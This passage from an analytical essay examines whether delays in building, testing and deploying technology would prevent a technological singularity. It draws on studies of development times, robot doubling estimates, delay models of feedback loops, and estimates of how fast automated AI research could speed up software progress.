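where *θ* is the percentage gain at the next step from 1% more input, measured before AI arrives. If *θ* is 0.5, an illustrative value, the limit is 2^(1/3), or 1.26. Ten times as much code would already bring nearly all of that gain, and a million times as much would add almost nothing. The limit disappears if AI takes over the human steps as well.

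The study is good evidence that speeding up part of a process can have a modest effect on the whole. It doesn't show that the remaining steps need a minimum time. A person who takes three days to approve a release may spend most of that time on other work, and an AI that could review code reliably might review it in minutes. The researchers also counted releases without measuring how much each contained. If each release contained twice as many improvements as before, total output would have risen by 160% rather than 30%. They had little information on quality, and their data left out software that companies use internally.

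The study also covered four app marketplaces. More new apps appeared overall, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release did not rise. Some of the apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet. Finding users is a diffusion problem, whereas the gap between commits and releases arises earlier, while developers are still turning code into a product.

### Robots that build robots

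The strongest reply to the argument from slow production is that AI could automate production too. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes how this might happen in three stages. First, AI directs human workers, perhaps increasing physical output about tenfold. Next, robots take over physical work, including building more robots and the factories that make them. Eventually, very small machines build things much faster than large ones can.

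In the robot stage, the speed of growth depends on how long the robots and their factories take to double in number. Forethought tentatively puts this at about a year with present physical technology and plenty of AI to control the machines. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, but the numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have at times doubled about every two years.

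Forethought bases its preferred estimate on American manufacturing, which used $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment to produce about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022. If all of that output were new buildings and equipment, it would match the value of the sector's existing stock in about two years. Forethought then assumes that highly capable AI managers would make the same equipment two to four times as productive, which cuts the time to a year or less. It expects the savings from running factories day and night to outweigh the cost of labour.

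The calculation ignores the fact that new machines start producing before the doubling is complete, which shortens the time to about 17 months even without better management. It also ignores wear, which partly offsets this. If 10% of machines wear out each year, the time rises to about 22 months. The doubling time also depends on how much of the output can become new machines. If only half can, because the rest pays for labour and other inputs, doubling takes about five years. Making everything two to four times as productive would then cut this to between 10 and 22 months. So "about a year" is plausible, but it depends heavily on the productivity gain, which is a guess.

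The manufacturing figures also leave out the mines, power stations and railways that supply the factories, and these would have to grow too. Many existing factories make food, medicines or paper and can't easily switch to making robots.

Forethought's other estimate, to which it gives less weight, starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in five months. But the price of a robot covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. Building new factories in weeks instead of a year or two would also be extremely expensive, as Mansfield's work on hurried projects suggests. Forethought therefore lengthens the estimate to one or two years, then halves it because AI would replace expensive human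 planning. Its appendix ends by giving the likely doubling time as "a few years", longer than the figure in the main text.

Even a slow start could lead to a very large robot workforce. Going from 100,000 humanoid robots to a billion takes about 13 doublings, or 13 years at one doubling a year. Forethought expects robots to become cheaper as factories make more of them, so that their growth rate doubles after every one to five doublings in their number. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings in number, reaching a billion would take a little under six years. If it doubled after every five, it would take about eight. If the first doubling took two years instead of one, all these times would double.

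Forethought goes further and suggests that doublings could eventually take days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. These animals show that fast reproduction is physically possible, but they are weak evidence about factories because animals can reproduce without making complex parts such as computer chips.

The one-year estimate applies once AI can control robots as well as people control their bodies, and it leaves out the time needed to develop such robots. It is also about making more of the machines people already know how to build. A new machine may still need years of correction, as EUV did after 2013, and using robots to build more copies of its light source would not have made the light brighter. Forethought acknowledges that if one type of equipment stays slow to produce, it could hold up all the others. The machines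 that make advanced chips are an obvious candidate.

Robot builders would help most where construction causes the delay. If they could build a reactor like ITER in two years instead of more than twenty, physicists could test a new design, learn from its faults and build another within a few years. The robots could also build several designs at once. But physicists would still have to run each reactor long enough to see how its walls wear out.

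## Measured development times and whether they are shrinking

Several groups of researchers have timed the development of many technologies by a single rule. Their results give a better idea of what is normal than examples chosen for being slow, such as extreme ultraviolet lithography, which took 33 years to reach the market, or fusion power, which has taken far longer. The results also make it possible to check whether development has become faster as knowledge has grown.

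### From prototype to widespread use

Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, timed 13 technologies, most of them energy-related. They measured development time from the first prototype test to the first sale, and diffusion from the first sale until the number in use reached 20% of its highest level. For power stations, they used the first commercial unit to supply the grid instead of the first sale, and installed capacity instead of the number in use.

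| Technology and market | First prototype | First sale | Development time (years) | Diffusion (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, US | 1885 | 1908 | 23 | 46 |
| Cathode-ray televisions, US | 1912 | 1938 | 26 | 18 |
| Nuclear power, France | 1941 | 1959 | 18 | 21 |
| Efficient gas power stations, UK | 1949 | 1990 | 41 | 5 |
| Solar power, Germany | 1954 | 1991 | 37 | 18 |
| Video recorders, UK | 1956 | 1975 | 19 | 8 |
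| Wind power, Denmark | 1957 | 1979 | 22 | 18 |
| Cash cards, UK | 1964 | 1971 | 7 | 15 |
| Mobile phones, US | 1970 | 1983 | 13 | 16 |
| Compact fluorescent bulbs, UK | 1976 | 1981 | 5 | 27 |
| Lithium-ion batteries, worldwide | 1979 | 1991 | 12 | 15 |
| LCD televisions, worldwide | 1988 | 1993 | 5 | 15 |
| LED lights, UK | 1992 | 2002 | 10 | Not complete by 2016 |

Development and diffusion together took between 20 and 69 years, with a median of 32. Much of that time was diffusion, and the median time to the first sale was only 18 years.

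Some of these development times depend heavily on the chosen dates. Gross and colleagues date the car's arrival on the market to Ford's Model T in 1908, but Karl Benz was selling cars by 1888, three years after he built his first one. The 41 years for gas power stations are a poor measure of how long the engineering took, because customers in Japan and France bought large ones in 1970. European rules then restricted the use of gas for electricity from 1975 to 1990.

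### Medicines

In 2008 Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues traced a few dozen treatments, each with a paper cited more than 1,000 times, back to their first published descriptions. The median time from the first description to the highly cited paper was 24 years, and the middle half of the times ranged from 14 to 44 years, according to a 2011 review by Morris, Wooding and Grant, *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*. These times can't be compared directly with those for televisions, because they end with a highly cited paper rather than a product on sale.

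McNamee, Walsh and Ledley (2017), in *Timelines of translational science*, used regulatory approval as the end point. They began with all 138 new drugs that American regulators approved from 2010 to 2014, excluding imaging agents and new versions of existing drugs. For each drug, they identified the main molecule it acts on or copies and counted the papers about that molecule over time. They could fit a standard growth curve to these counts for 102 of the drugs. From the start of rapid growth in the research, drugs took a median of about 28 years to enter human trials and 36 years to win approval.

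### Whether products have to wait for the research to mature

McNamee and colleagues also asked whether a drug can succeed while scientists are still working out the basic biology. If it usually can't, much of the delay is time spent learning that biology, which AI might speed up.

They assume that the logarithm of the total number of papers, *N*, follows an S-shaped curve:

log *N* = log *L* / (1 + e^(−*g*(*t* − *m*)))

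Here *L* is the eventual number of papers, *g* sets how fast the field grows and *m* is the midpoint. Research begins in earnest where the curve bends upwards most sharply, 1.32/*g* years before the midpoint, and becomes "established" where the curve bends downwards most sharply, 1.32/*g* years after the midpoint. A field that will eventually produce 10,000 papers begins in earnest at about 7 papers and becomes established at about 1,400. A field therefore becomes established after its fastest percentage growth but before most of its papers are published.

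Research on the typical drug's target took 25 years to get from the first point to the second. None of the 102 drugs won approval before the research on its target was established, and 73 entered trials only after that. Those 73 spent an average of 8.5 years in trials, compared with 11.5 years for the 29 that entered earlier.

The three-year difference is weaker evidence than it looks. All the drugs won approval within the same five years, so any drug that entered trials early must have spent a long time in them. For example, if research on a drug's target became established in 2000 and the drug won approval in 2012, it must have spent more than 12 years in trials if it entered them before 2000. The finding that no drug succeeded early has a similar weakness. The method can't identify an established point while a field is still growing exponentially, and McNamee and colleagues had to leave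 out 19 drugs because the research on their targets didn't fit the curve, so some of those drugs could have succeeded early.

Cancer drugs provide a better test because their approvals span several decades. *Modeling timelines for translational science in cancer; the impact of technological maturation* (McNamee and Ledley, 2017) separates drugs designed around a known biological target from drugs found by screening many compounds for a useful effect. Of the 73 designed drugs (including biological products such as antibodies), 86% won approval after the relevant research was established, while 68% of the 65 drugs found by screening won approval before that point.

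This fits the earlier history of steam engines and deep learning, where people who could test many variations didn't need a theory first. Part of the contrast may reflect the period, since companies relied more on screening in the decades when hardly any of this research was mature. McNamee and Ledley also consider whether causation runs the other way, with scientists publishing less about a target once a drug for it is nearly ready. But they point out that successful drugs found by screening didn't have this effect.

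On balance, the two studies suggest that missing knowledge delays designed drugs, and that this delay makes up most of the total development time. This supports the case for a singularity. If AI made everything before the trials ten times faster and left the typical eight years of trials unchanged, the median drug would take about 11 years instead of 36. But the papers McNamee and colleagues counted report experiments on cells, animals and patients, and many of these experiments have to run for a fixed time. Nobody has measured how much of the 28 years before trials researchers spent thinking and how much they spent waiting for results.

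### From papers to patents

Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones measured the gap between science and technology across all fields in their 2017 paper *The Dual Frontier*. They linked 4.8 million American patents with 32 million research papers. A paper that a patent cites is one step away from technology, a paper cited by that paper is two steps away, and so on. About 80% of papers with at least one citation connected to a later patent in this way, and 61% of patents connected back to a paper. The usual distance was two to four steps.

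These results show that most research is eventually connected to invention, usually indirectly. They don't measure development time, because the steps are citations rather than years and a patent doesn't require a working product. Whittle, for example, patented his engine seven years before he had a working one. Mathematics, where knowledge is growing fastest in 2026, was among the fields farthest from patents, so its results usually pass through several other papers before anyone uses them in an invention.

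### How long countries take to adopt an invention

The most widely quoted long delay comes from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010). It covered 15 technologies in 166 countries and estimated that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. The delays varied widely, with a standard deviation of 39 years in the 2008 draft, where the average was 47 years.

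This average mainly measures diffusion, since it includes the time that poor countries took to start using railways and telephones that rich countries already had. It is also an estimate from a model. Use of a technology typically grows quickly at first and then more slowly, so Comin and Hobijn inferred each country's adoption date from the shape of its growth curve.

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years between invention and adoption. The average for each technology ranged from 119 years for steam and motor ships to two years for 4G mobile networks. Only 57% of their estimates were precise and plausible enough to use, and they counted adoption dates up to ten years before the invention as plausible.

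### Whether the times have fallen

Comparing older and newer technologies gives a mixed answer.

| What researchers timed | Earlier technologies | Later technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype to first sale, consumer products (Gross and colleagues) | 19–26 years for three with prototypes before 1960 | 5–13 years for six with later prototypes |
| Prototype to first commercial use, power stations (Gross and colleagues) | 18 and 41 years for prototypes of the 1940s | 37 and 22 years for prototypes of the 1950s |
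| Key discovery to drug on sale (McNamee and colleagues, citing others) | Average of 25 years for drugs introduced 1965–1992 | Median of 22 years for drugs approved 1999–2013 |
| First human trial to approval (McNamee and Ledley; McNamee and colleagues) | Average of 7 years for cancer drugs approved 1990–2006 | Average of 9.4 years for all types approved 2010–2014 |
| Invention to adoption, rich countries (Fink and colleagues) | Starting level | About half as long for an invention made a century later |

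Among consumer products, televisions have taken less time to develop, but the size of the fall depends on the starting date. Cathode-ray televisions took 26 years to go on sale and LCD televisions took five. But engineers had been making cathode-ray tubes since 1897 and other liquid crystal displays since 1968. Counting from those dates gives 41 and 25 years, a much smaller proportional fall.

Recent technologies also look fast because the slow ones haven't reached the market yet. Gross and colleagues published their study in 2018, so it could include a product with a 1990 prototype only if that product had succeeded within 28 years. One that needs 50 years won't go on sale until 2040. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of widespread use creates a further bias. By their count, German solar power reached 20% of its peak in 2009, but capacity has more than doubled since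 they did the calculation, so the same rule would now give a date about two years later.

The record for adoption has the same problems. Fink and colleagues include only three technologies from after 1990, all of them generations of mobile network. They date 4G from its commercial launch in 2009, although engineers had started work on the standard about five years earlier. They date solar power from a laboratory cell in 1954, long before anyone could buy a solar power station, and get an average of 56 years. This difference in starting dates accounts for only part of the apparent acceleration, since the trend began well before mobile phones. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, also found that countries' use of technologies developed since 1925 had converged three times as fast as their use of older ones.

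Development times in medicine have fallen only slightly, from 25 to 22 years, although knowledge has grown enormously. Scientists published about 700,000 papers on cancer between 1950 and 1985, and by 2012 the total was over 2.7 million. The small fall in development times could easily come from differences between the two studies, and there is no sign that trials have become shorter.

The additional knowledge may still have saved time. Drug developers may have used it to work on harder diseases, and regulators now ask for more evidence, so development might have taken even longer without it. An explosion of knowledge could shorten development considerably if it outpaced this rise in difficulty, but the historical figures don't show whether it would.

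Countries that adopt a technology late offer another test, because they can learn from the first country's mistakes. *Time to get ready* (2018) examined the formative phase of energy technologies, the early period before a market is established. This phase was long in both the first countries and those that followed, and only the latest regions showed signs of going faster. Existing knowledge therefore didn't remove the delay. But a country without customers or subsidies for wind turbines will be slow to build them however well its engineers understand them.

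### Gene therapy and CRISPR

Gene therapy developed slowly. In 1972 Theodore Friedmann and Richard Roblin discussed treating inherited diseases by giving patients working copies of faulty genes. In September 1990 a four-year-old girl with a severe immune disorder became the first patient treated in an approved trial. European regulators first approved a gene therapy in 2012, and American regulators did so in 2017. Counting from that first patient, the development time was 22 years for Europe and 27 for the United States.

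The main difficulty was getting genes into cells safely. Researchers usually used disabled viruses to carry them in. In 1999 an 18-year-old volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, died after his immune system reacted violently to the virus. A few years later, several children whose immune disorder had been successfully treated developed leukaemia, because the virus had inserted the gene it carried next to one that controls cell growth. Scientists knew this could happen in principle, but learned how serious the risk was only by treating children and following them for years.

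A shortage of money doesn't fully explain the delay. Investors put more than $5 billion into gene therapy companies before 2012, according to McNamee and Ledley, and none of those investments led to a product. Most of the money went to methods that were still in the first half of their growth curve. McNamee and Ledley suggest that investing so early may itself have slowed the field.

CRISPR treatments arrived much faster, with a development time of just over 11 years. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that researchers can direct to cut DNA at a chosen place. They demonstrated this in a test tube in June 2012, and in November 2023 British regulators approved Casgevy, a CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease and a related blood disorder.

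Sickle cell disease allows an unusually direct comparison because American regulators approved two treatments for it, Casgevy and Lyfgenia, on the same day, 8 December 2023. Lyfgenia, which uses a virus to add a gene, was first given to a sickle cell patient in 2014, nine years before approval. Casgevy was first given to one in 2019, so it took about half as long.

Casgevy's developers benefited from decades of earlier work. Doctors already knew how to remove a patient's blood stem cells, destroy the remaining ones with chemotherapy and put the altered cells back. The form of haemoglobin that babies have before birth doesn't cause sickling, and by 2008 geneticists had identified a gene that switches it off. Casgevy's developers could therefore use CRISPR to disable that gene in blood cells. This is good evidence that knowledge shortens development, but the developers still had to wait for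 results. In the main trial, a treatment counted as successful if the patient went at least 12 months without a severe pain crisis, as 29 of 31 patients did.

Casgevy's development time also depends on the starting date. Japanese researchers first noticed the repeated DNA sequences of CRISPR in 1987, but did not know their function. Counted from then, Casgevy took 36 years, the same as the median in McNamee and colleagues' study.

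Later treatments may need much less time. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia gave a baby with a life-threatening metabolic disease a gene-editing treatment that researchers had designed, tested and manufactured for him in about six months. He was a single patient and there was no conventional trial, so the development time isn't comparable with that of an approved product. But his case shows how quickly experts can adapt a method once they have developed it.

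### Modis's missing milestones

In 2002 the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis tried to measure the pace of change across all of history. He combined many authors' lists of turning points into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet. The gaps between them shrink towards the present. If the gaps had kept shrinking exponentially, several more milestones of similar importance would have appeared by the early 2020s, but Modis argued that none had. He concluded that change was following an S-shaped curve and would slow down.

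This is weaker evidence than any of the timing studies, because what counts as a milestone is a matter of opinion, while other people can check the date when televisions first went on sale. One of Modis's milestones includes the transistor, nuclear energy and the structure of DNA, which someone else might count as three. People also remember recent centuries in more detail than distant ones, so almost any list of important events will seem to speed up towards the present.

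Deciding whether milestones are missing depends even more on judgement, because an invention's importance often becomes clear only decades later. CRISPR and large language models are obvious candidates from the years since Modis made his list. Even if he were right that nothing important enough had happened, his count couldn't show whether the cause was slow development, a shortage of discoveries or bad luck.

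### What historical times can and cannot show

Almost all these datasets leave out failures. Gross and colleagues deliberately chose successful technologies, and McNamee and colleagues chose approved drugs. Fusion power couldn't appear in a sample of successful technologies until somebody sells it. In *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003), Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues instead followed 101 findings that scientists had described as medically promising around 1980. By 2002, regulators had licensed treatments based on only five, and doctors used only one of those widely. A study of licensed treatments would have included those five, with development times of about twenty years or less, and missed the other 96 findings.

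Researchers also choose the starting date after they know which discovery mattered. An earlier study of first-in-class drugs found a median of 22 years to approval, while McNamee and colleagues found 36. For drugs in both samples, McNamee and colleagues started counting an average of 12 years earlier, which accounts for most of the difference. Later reviews give the average for Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson's histories of important drugs as 19, 25 or 28 years, apparently because they use different starting points.

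Leaving out failures makes development look faster than it is, but measured times are also longer than necessary when findings are neglected. In the 2003 study, promising findings reached human testing about eight times as fast when one of the scientists worked in industry. Companies may have picked the easiest findings, so money and attention may not explain the whole difference. Still, the Manhattan Project suggests that money and attention can matter a great deal, and none of these datasets records spending.

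For these reasons, a median of 18 or 36 years isn't a minimum development time. For the drugs McNamee and colleagues studied, the time from first trial to approval ranged from four to 20 years, so a drug does not inherently need eight years. Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine went from its first trial to emergency authorisation in nine months, though a drug for a disease that progresses over years may well need longer.

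## What delays do to models of a technological singularity

Past development times don't reveal how short development could become, but anyone can work out what a delay of a given length would do to a forecast. The effect depends mostly on whether the delay comes after a discovery or inside the loop in which each generation of technology helps to create the next. (The worked examples below use invented numbers unless they name a source, and are only illustrations.)

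### A constant lag

Suppose knowledge doubles every 2 years and technological capability always trails it by 20 years. Knowledge doubles ten times in 20 years, so capability is always 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times lower than knowledge. But capability also doubles every 2 years, so finished products show the same growth as discoveries, 20 years later.

If knowledge instead grew as 1/(2035 − year), it would become infinite in 2035 and capability would follow in 2055. In 2034 knowledge would be 21 times as high as capability, and a month before 2035 it would be 241 times as high. People could live through most of an explosion of knowledge while the technology around them hardly changed, so ordinary-looking power stations and hospitals are weak evidence that no singularity is coming.

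If AI shortens the lag, capability grows faster than knowledge for a while. For example, if the lag falls from 20 years to 10 over a decade, capability advances through 20 years' worth of knowledge in those 10 years. If it would otherwise have doubled every two years, it doubles every year during that decade.

All this assumes that knowledge can keep growing without the technology still in development. If researchers need the next chips or instruments to make the next discoveries, the delay is part of the feedback loop between technology and knowledge, and it does more than postpone the singularity.

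### A delay inside the feedback loop

Let *A* be the level of technology, and suppose that it grows at a speed equal to its own square:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*(*t*)²

If *A* is 1 at *t* = 0, the solution is *A* = 1/(1 − *t*). Technology reaches 2 at *t* = 0.5, 10 at *t* = 0.9 and 100 at *t* = 0.99, and becomes infinite at *t* = 1. The equation assumes that every improvement starts helping with the next one immediately.

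Now suppose that people need one unit of time to put each improvement into use. The speed of growth then depends on the level of technology one unit earlier:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*(*t* − 1)²

If *A* was 1 at all times up to *t* = 0, we can solve this one unit at a time:

- Until *t* = 1, researchers are still using technology of level 1. *A* grows at a speed of 1 and reaches 2.
- Between *t* = 1 and *t* = 2, the technology in use is at level *t*, so *A* grows at a speed of *t*². It gains (2³ − 1³)/3, or 2.3, and reaches 4.3.
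- Between *t* = 2 and *t* = 3, the same method gives a gain of 9.0, and *A* reaches 13.3.

Continuing the calculation gives *A* as about 78 at *t* = 4 and nearly 1,600 at *t* = 5. *A* never becomes infinite, because its speed depends on an earlier, finite level. It still outgrows every exponential. An exponential multiplies by the same factor in each unit of time, while *A* multiplies by 2, 2.2, 3.1, 5.9 and then about 20.

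In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that this is true in general. With a fixed delay in the loop, technology can't become infinite by any finite date, however much each round improves it. Ord calls the time each round takes the *generation time*, and compares the process to the howl when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the microphone and loudspeaker are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart, because the sound takes that long to travel between them.

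Many economic models have no generation time, and in the usual ones any growth that keeps accelerating leads to an infinity. Ord gives an example of accelerating growth that does not. Suppose some measure of AI grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continued, the measure would grow roughly as e^(0.05*t*²), with *t* in months, which is faster than any exponential but finite at every date. Kurzweil expected growth of this general kind, and found it hard to see how infinite knowledge could come from a finite world.

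A short delay also makes little difference at first. In the equation without a delay, *A* takes 1/(2*A*) units of time to double, and a delay starts to matter once that doubling time is about as short as the delay. If one unit is ten years, a one-year delay starts to matter when technology reaches about 5 times its original level, and a one-month delay when technology reaches about 60 times that level.

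### When the delay shrinks

Better technology may shorten the delay as well. Suppose the delay is always 1/*A*, so that it halves whenever technology doubles. The infinity can then return. One solution of the equation is

*A* = 2.15/(2.15 − *t*)

which is 1 at *t* = 0 and becomes infinite at *t* = 2.15. (This assumes that technology was already following the same curve before *t* = 0.) The shrinking delay a little more than doubles the wait for the singularity but doesn't prevent it.

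The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simpler case in 1985, which Ord uses as an example. In it, AI systems take over the research that makes computers faster, and they need 2 years to double the speed of computers. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 1 year, the one after that 6 months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings therefore take a total of 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

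Ord proves that *A* can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to an infinite one. It isn't enough for the generation time to approach zero. If successive generations take 1 year, ½ a year, ⅓ of a year, ¼ of a year and so on, the total time is infinite, so there is no singularity. The size of the improvements matters surprisingly little, because adding the same small amount to *A* in every generation still makes it infinite if the generation time shrinks fast enough.

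A model can produce a mathematical singularity only if the delay has no minimum, because even a one-second minimum prevents growth from reaching infinity in finite time.

The length of the minimum matters much more in practice. This table adds one to Solomonoff's example:

| Shortest possible generation | Speed of computers after 4 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4 times higher | 32 times higher |
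| 1 year | 8 times higher | 512 times higher |
| 3 months | 32 times higher | About 540 million times higher |
| No minimum | Infinite | – |

To refute a singularity in Vinge's sense, a sceptic would need to show that the minimum delay is years rather than months. Ord adds that progress could be dangerous without accelerating. If AI made AI research ten times faster and the pace then stayed constant, society would have to cope with a decade's progress every year.

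Ord thinks the generation time probably has a minimum, though he bases this on an argument rather than a measurement. In the path he finds plausible, progress accelerates while automation shortens the generation time, then becomes a very fast exponential, and finally flattens as AI approaches some limit on how good it can get. He warns that nobody can identify the path from a stretch of past data, because a period of acceleration fits both a curve that becomes infinite and one that doesn't.

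An infinity can be harmless if it comes from the choice of measure. For example, the average time between an AI system's mistakes goes to infinity as the system approaches perfect reliability on some set of tasks. Reaching infinity would mean only that the system gets every task right.

### When the slowest task sets the pace

These equations treat technology as a single quantity, but a research project consists of many tasks, and AI won't speed them all up equally. In the strictest model, the slowest task determines how fast the project goes, so a project already waiting for experiments wouldn't finish any sooner with a thousand times as much analysis.

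Benjamin Jones, the economist who described the burden of knowledge, has a more flexible version. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, makes the rate of progress proportional to

(average of *x*^*θ*)^(1/*θ*)

where *x* is the output at each task and *θ* sets how far plenty of one thing can make up for a shortage of another. Suppose a project has two equally important tasks, each with an output of 1, and AI greatly improves one of them.

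| *θ* | Type of average | Progress if one task improves 100-fold | If it improves without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary mean | 50.5 times | No limit |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 10 times | No limit |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| −∞ | Strict weakest link | No change | No change |

Amdahl's law, which gave the effect of fixed waits on a project, uses the harmonic mean. Jones mostly uses *θ* = −1, which is about the median of the estimates he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor made for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. But that study looked at how team members' abilities combine, so it is only indirect evidence about people and machines.

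Jones assumes that machines and other non-labour inputs account for a third of research spending. If all of them became infinitely productive, research would go 1/(2/3)² = 2.25 times as fast. Some of that third pays for things like telescopes, particle accelerators and buildings. If AI could do only half of what the non-labour inputs do, research would go at most 1.44 times as fast.

AI makes a much bigger difference when it takes over work that people do now. If infinitely productive machines leave people with a fraction *ρ* of their present tasks, research speeds up by at most

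1/(2*ρ*/3)²

If AI automates a quarter of people's tasks, the speed-up is limited to a factor of 4. The limit rises to 225 with 90% of tasks automated and 22,500 with 99%. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over slightly more than half of the tasks.

These are limits on progress per dollar and don't imply a minimum development time. In Jones's model, doubling the research budget doubles progress, so the remaining human tasks are expensive rather than slow. The 2.25 in his example is 1.5 × 1.5. Research speeds up by a factor of 1.5 because the machines' tasks no longer delay it, and by another 1.5 because the laboratory can spend the money it saves on more human work. If the remaining tasks were a year of treatment or neutron bombardment, the saved money wouldn't help, and the limit would be 1.5.

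Jones supports a low *θ* by noting that his computer finishes in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced nearly that much faster. This is good evidence that excelling at a few tasks isn't enough, but weaker evidence about AI that can do nearly all tasks, since a limit of 22,500 would hardly reassure anyone worried about a singularity. Jones thinks the gains could be enormous in pure mathematics and software design but modest in drug development and particle physics.

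He adds that bottlenecks may apply twice, because the slowest industries tend to hold back the economy just as the slowest tasks hold back a project.

### Feedback between industries

Industries can also speed each other up. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedbacks together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, a singularity occurs within six years if AI does all software research but only 5% of the research in other sectors.

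They also find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over tasks fast enough. This is compatible with Jones's results, because his limits apply to a given share of automated tasks and rise without bound if the share left to people keeps falling towards zero.

Together, two sectors can grow to infinity in a finite time even if neither could alone. Suppose, for example, that software quality *S* and chip quality *H* both start at 1, and that each grows at a rate of *S*^0.6 × *H*^0.6. If chips never improve, software grows more slowly than an exponential and reaches about 16 at *t* = 5. If both improve, they stay equal, so each grows at a rate of *S*^1.2 and becomes infinite at *t* = 5.

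Suppose that every improvement in chips takes some fixed time to design and manufacture. The infinity then disappears, because software can't become infinite without better chips, and those always come after a delay. If software's own exponent were above 1, it would explode despite the delay in chips. A delay in a slow industry therefore rules out an infinity only if no faster loop can produce one by itself. The six-year result of Davidson and colleagues likewise requires at least one explosive loop whose delay can shrink towards zero, and software is the obvious candidate.

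### Why a software-only loop avoids most physical delays

Forethought considers what would happen if AI systems did all AI research on a fixed stock of chips. They could improve the design of neural networks, the training methods, the data, and the programs that let a model use tools. Each improvement would make the AI systems more capable or let the same chips run more of them.

This loop needs no new hardware, because a more efficient way of running a model is just a new program, which a company can test on the chips it already has and then copy to all of them almost immediately. Ord estimates that AI could complete some loops in seconds, such as redesigning the program that surrounds a model. Better training methods take months, and a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography would take decades. He doubts that the fastest loops would lead to much improvement alone, because a model that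 only rewrites the program around it soon runs out of useful changes.

Existing chips could support a huge automated research staff. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the September 2026 paper by Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others, estimates that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a person up to a day. At that rate, the chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, though the figure could be ten times too high or too low. The estimate also assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would cost no more to run than today's.

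Slow factories and slow trials therefore do little to rule out an explosion in AI software. They could limit what the resulting AI does in the rest of the world, including an industrial explosion in which robots build more robots. The software loop could also be slowed by experiments that need many chips and by long training runs.

### Experiments on a fixed supply of chips

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to salaries. If companies respond to cheaper computing by shifting strongly from staff to chips, the two can probably replace each other.

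In their basic model, the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, meaning a 1% rise in salaries relative to the price of computing went with about 2.6% more research computing per employee. An elasticity above 1 means plentiful AI researchers could make up for scarce chips, for example by designing better experiments. A software explosion would then be possible if the returns to research effort, *r*, are also above 1.

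Their alternative model assumes that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the biggest models. Progress then depends on how many of these experiments a company can afford, and each one becomes more expensive as the models grow. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If it is zero, adding researchers without adding large experiments would produce no extra progress. An explosion would then require ideas to become *easier* to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think this is implausible, because if it were true, human researchers alone could have caused an explosion.

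Neither estimate is reliable. The data contain only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. No figures were available for research computing, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption is a particular problem for the pessimistic model, because it fixes the number of large experiments a company can run, so the data can't show what happens when that number changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

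The answer may depend mainly on how much researchers can learn from small models. If experiments at a thousandth of the full size gave reliable results, a company could run a thousand of them for the price of one full-size experiment. That would be a large one-time gain, but to escape the limit altogether, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the properties of large models from small ones. Researchers can already predict some of these properties, but Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed.

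A shortage of chips also differs from a minimum development time, since a company that buys more chips can run more experiments at once.

### Three-month training runs

Chan and colleagues discuss computing as one of four frictions that could slow an intelligence explosion, and the evidence on all four is incomplete.

| Friction | What they conclude |
|---|---|
| Research gets harder | Probably doesn't prevent an explosion, but the data are limited |
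| Limits on computing and data | Mixed evidence on computing; data may be a problem mainly where AI can't test its own attempts quickly |
| Tasks that are hard to automate | Need not prevent an explosion if automation is fast enough, but the evidence is indirect |
| Processes that take a long time | No direct evidence |

Their best-known figure comes from the friction with the best data. They average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three kinds of AI software and put them into the standard equation, the one Trammell criticised for allowing progress at any speed. With AI doing all the research, the growth rate of software quality is then proportional to *A*^0.39. Every time software becomes twice as good, its growth rate rises by 31%, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine of them take

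4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year of progress at the starting pace takes about five weeks. This is the source of the claim that AI progress could accelerate tenfold within about a year and a half.

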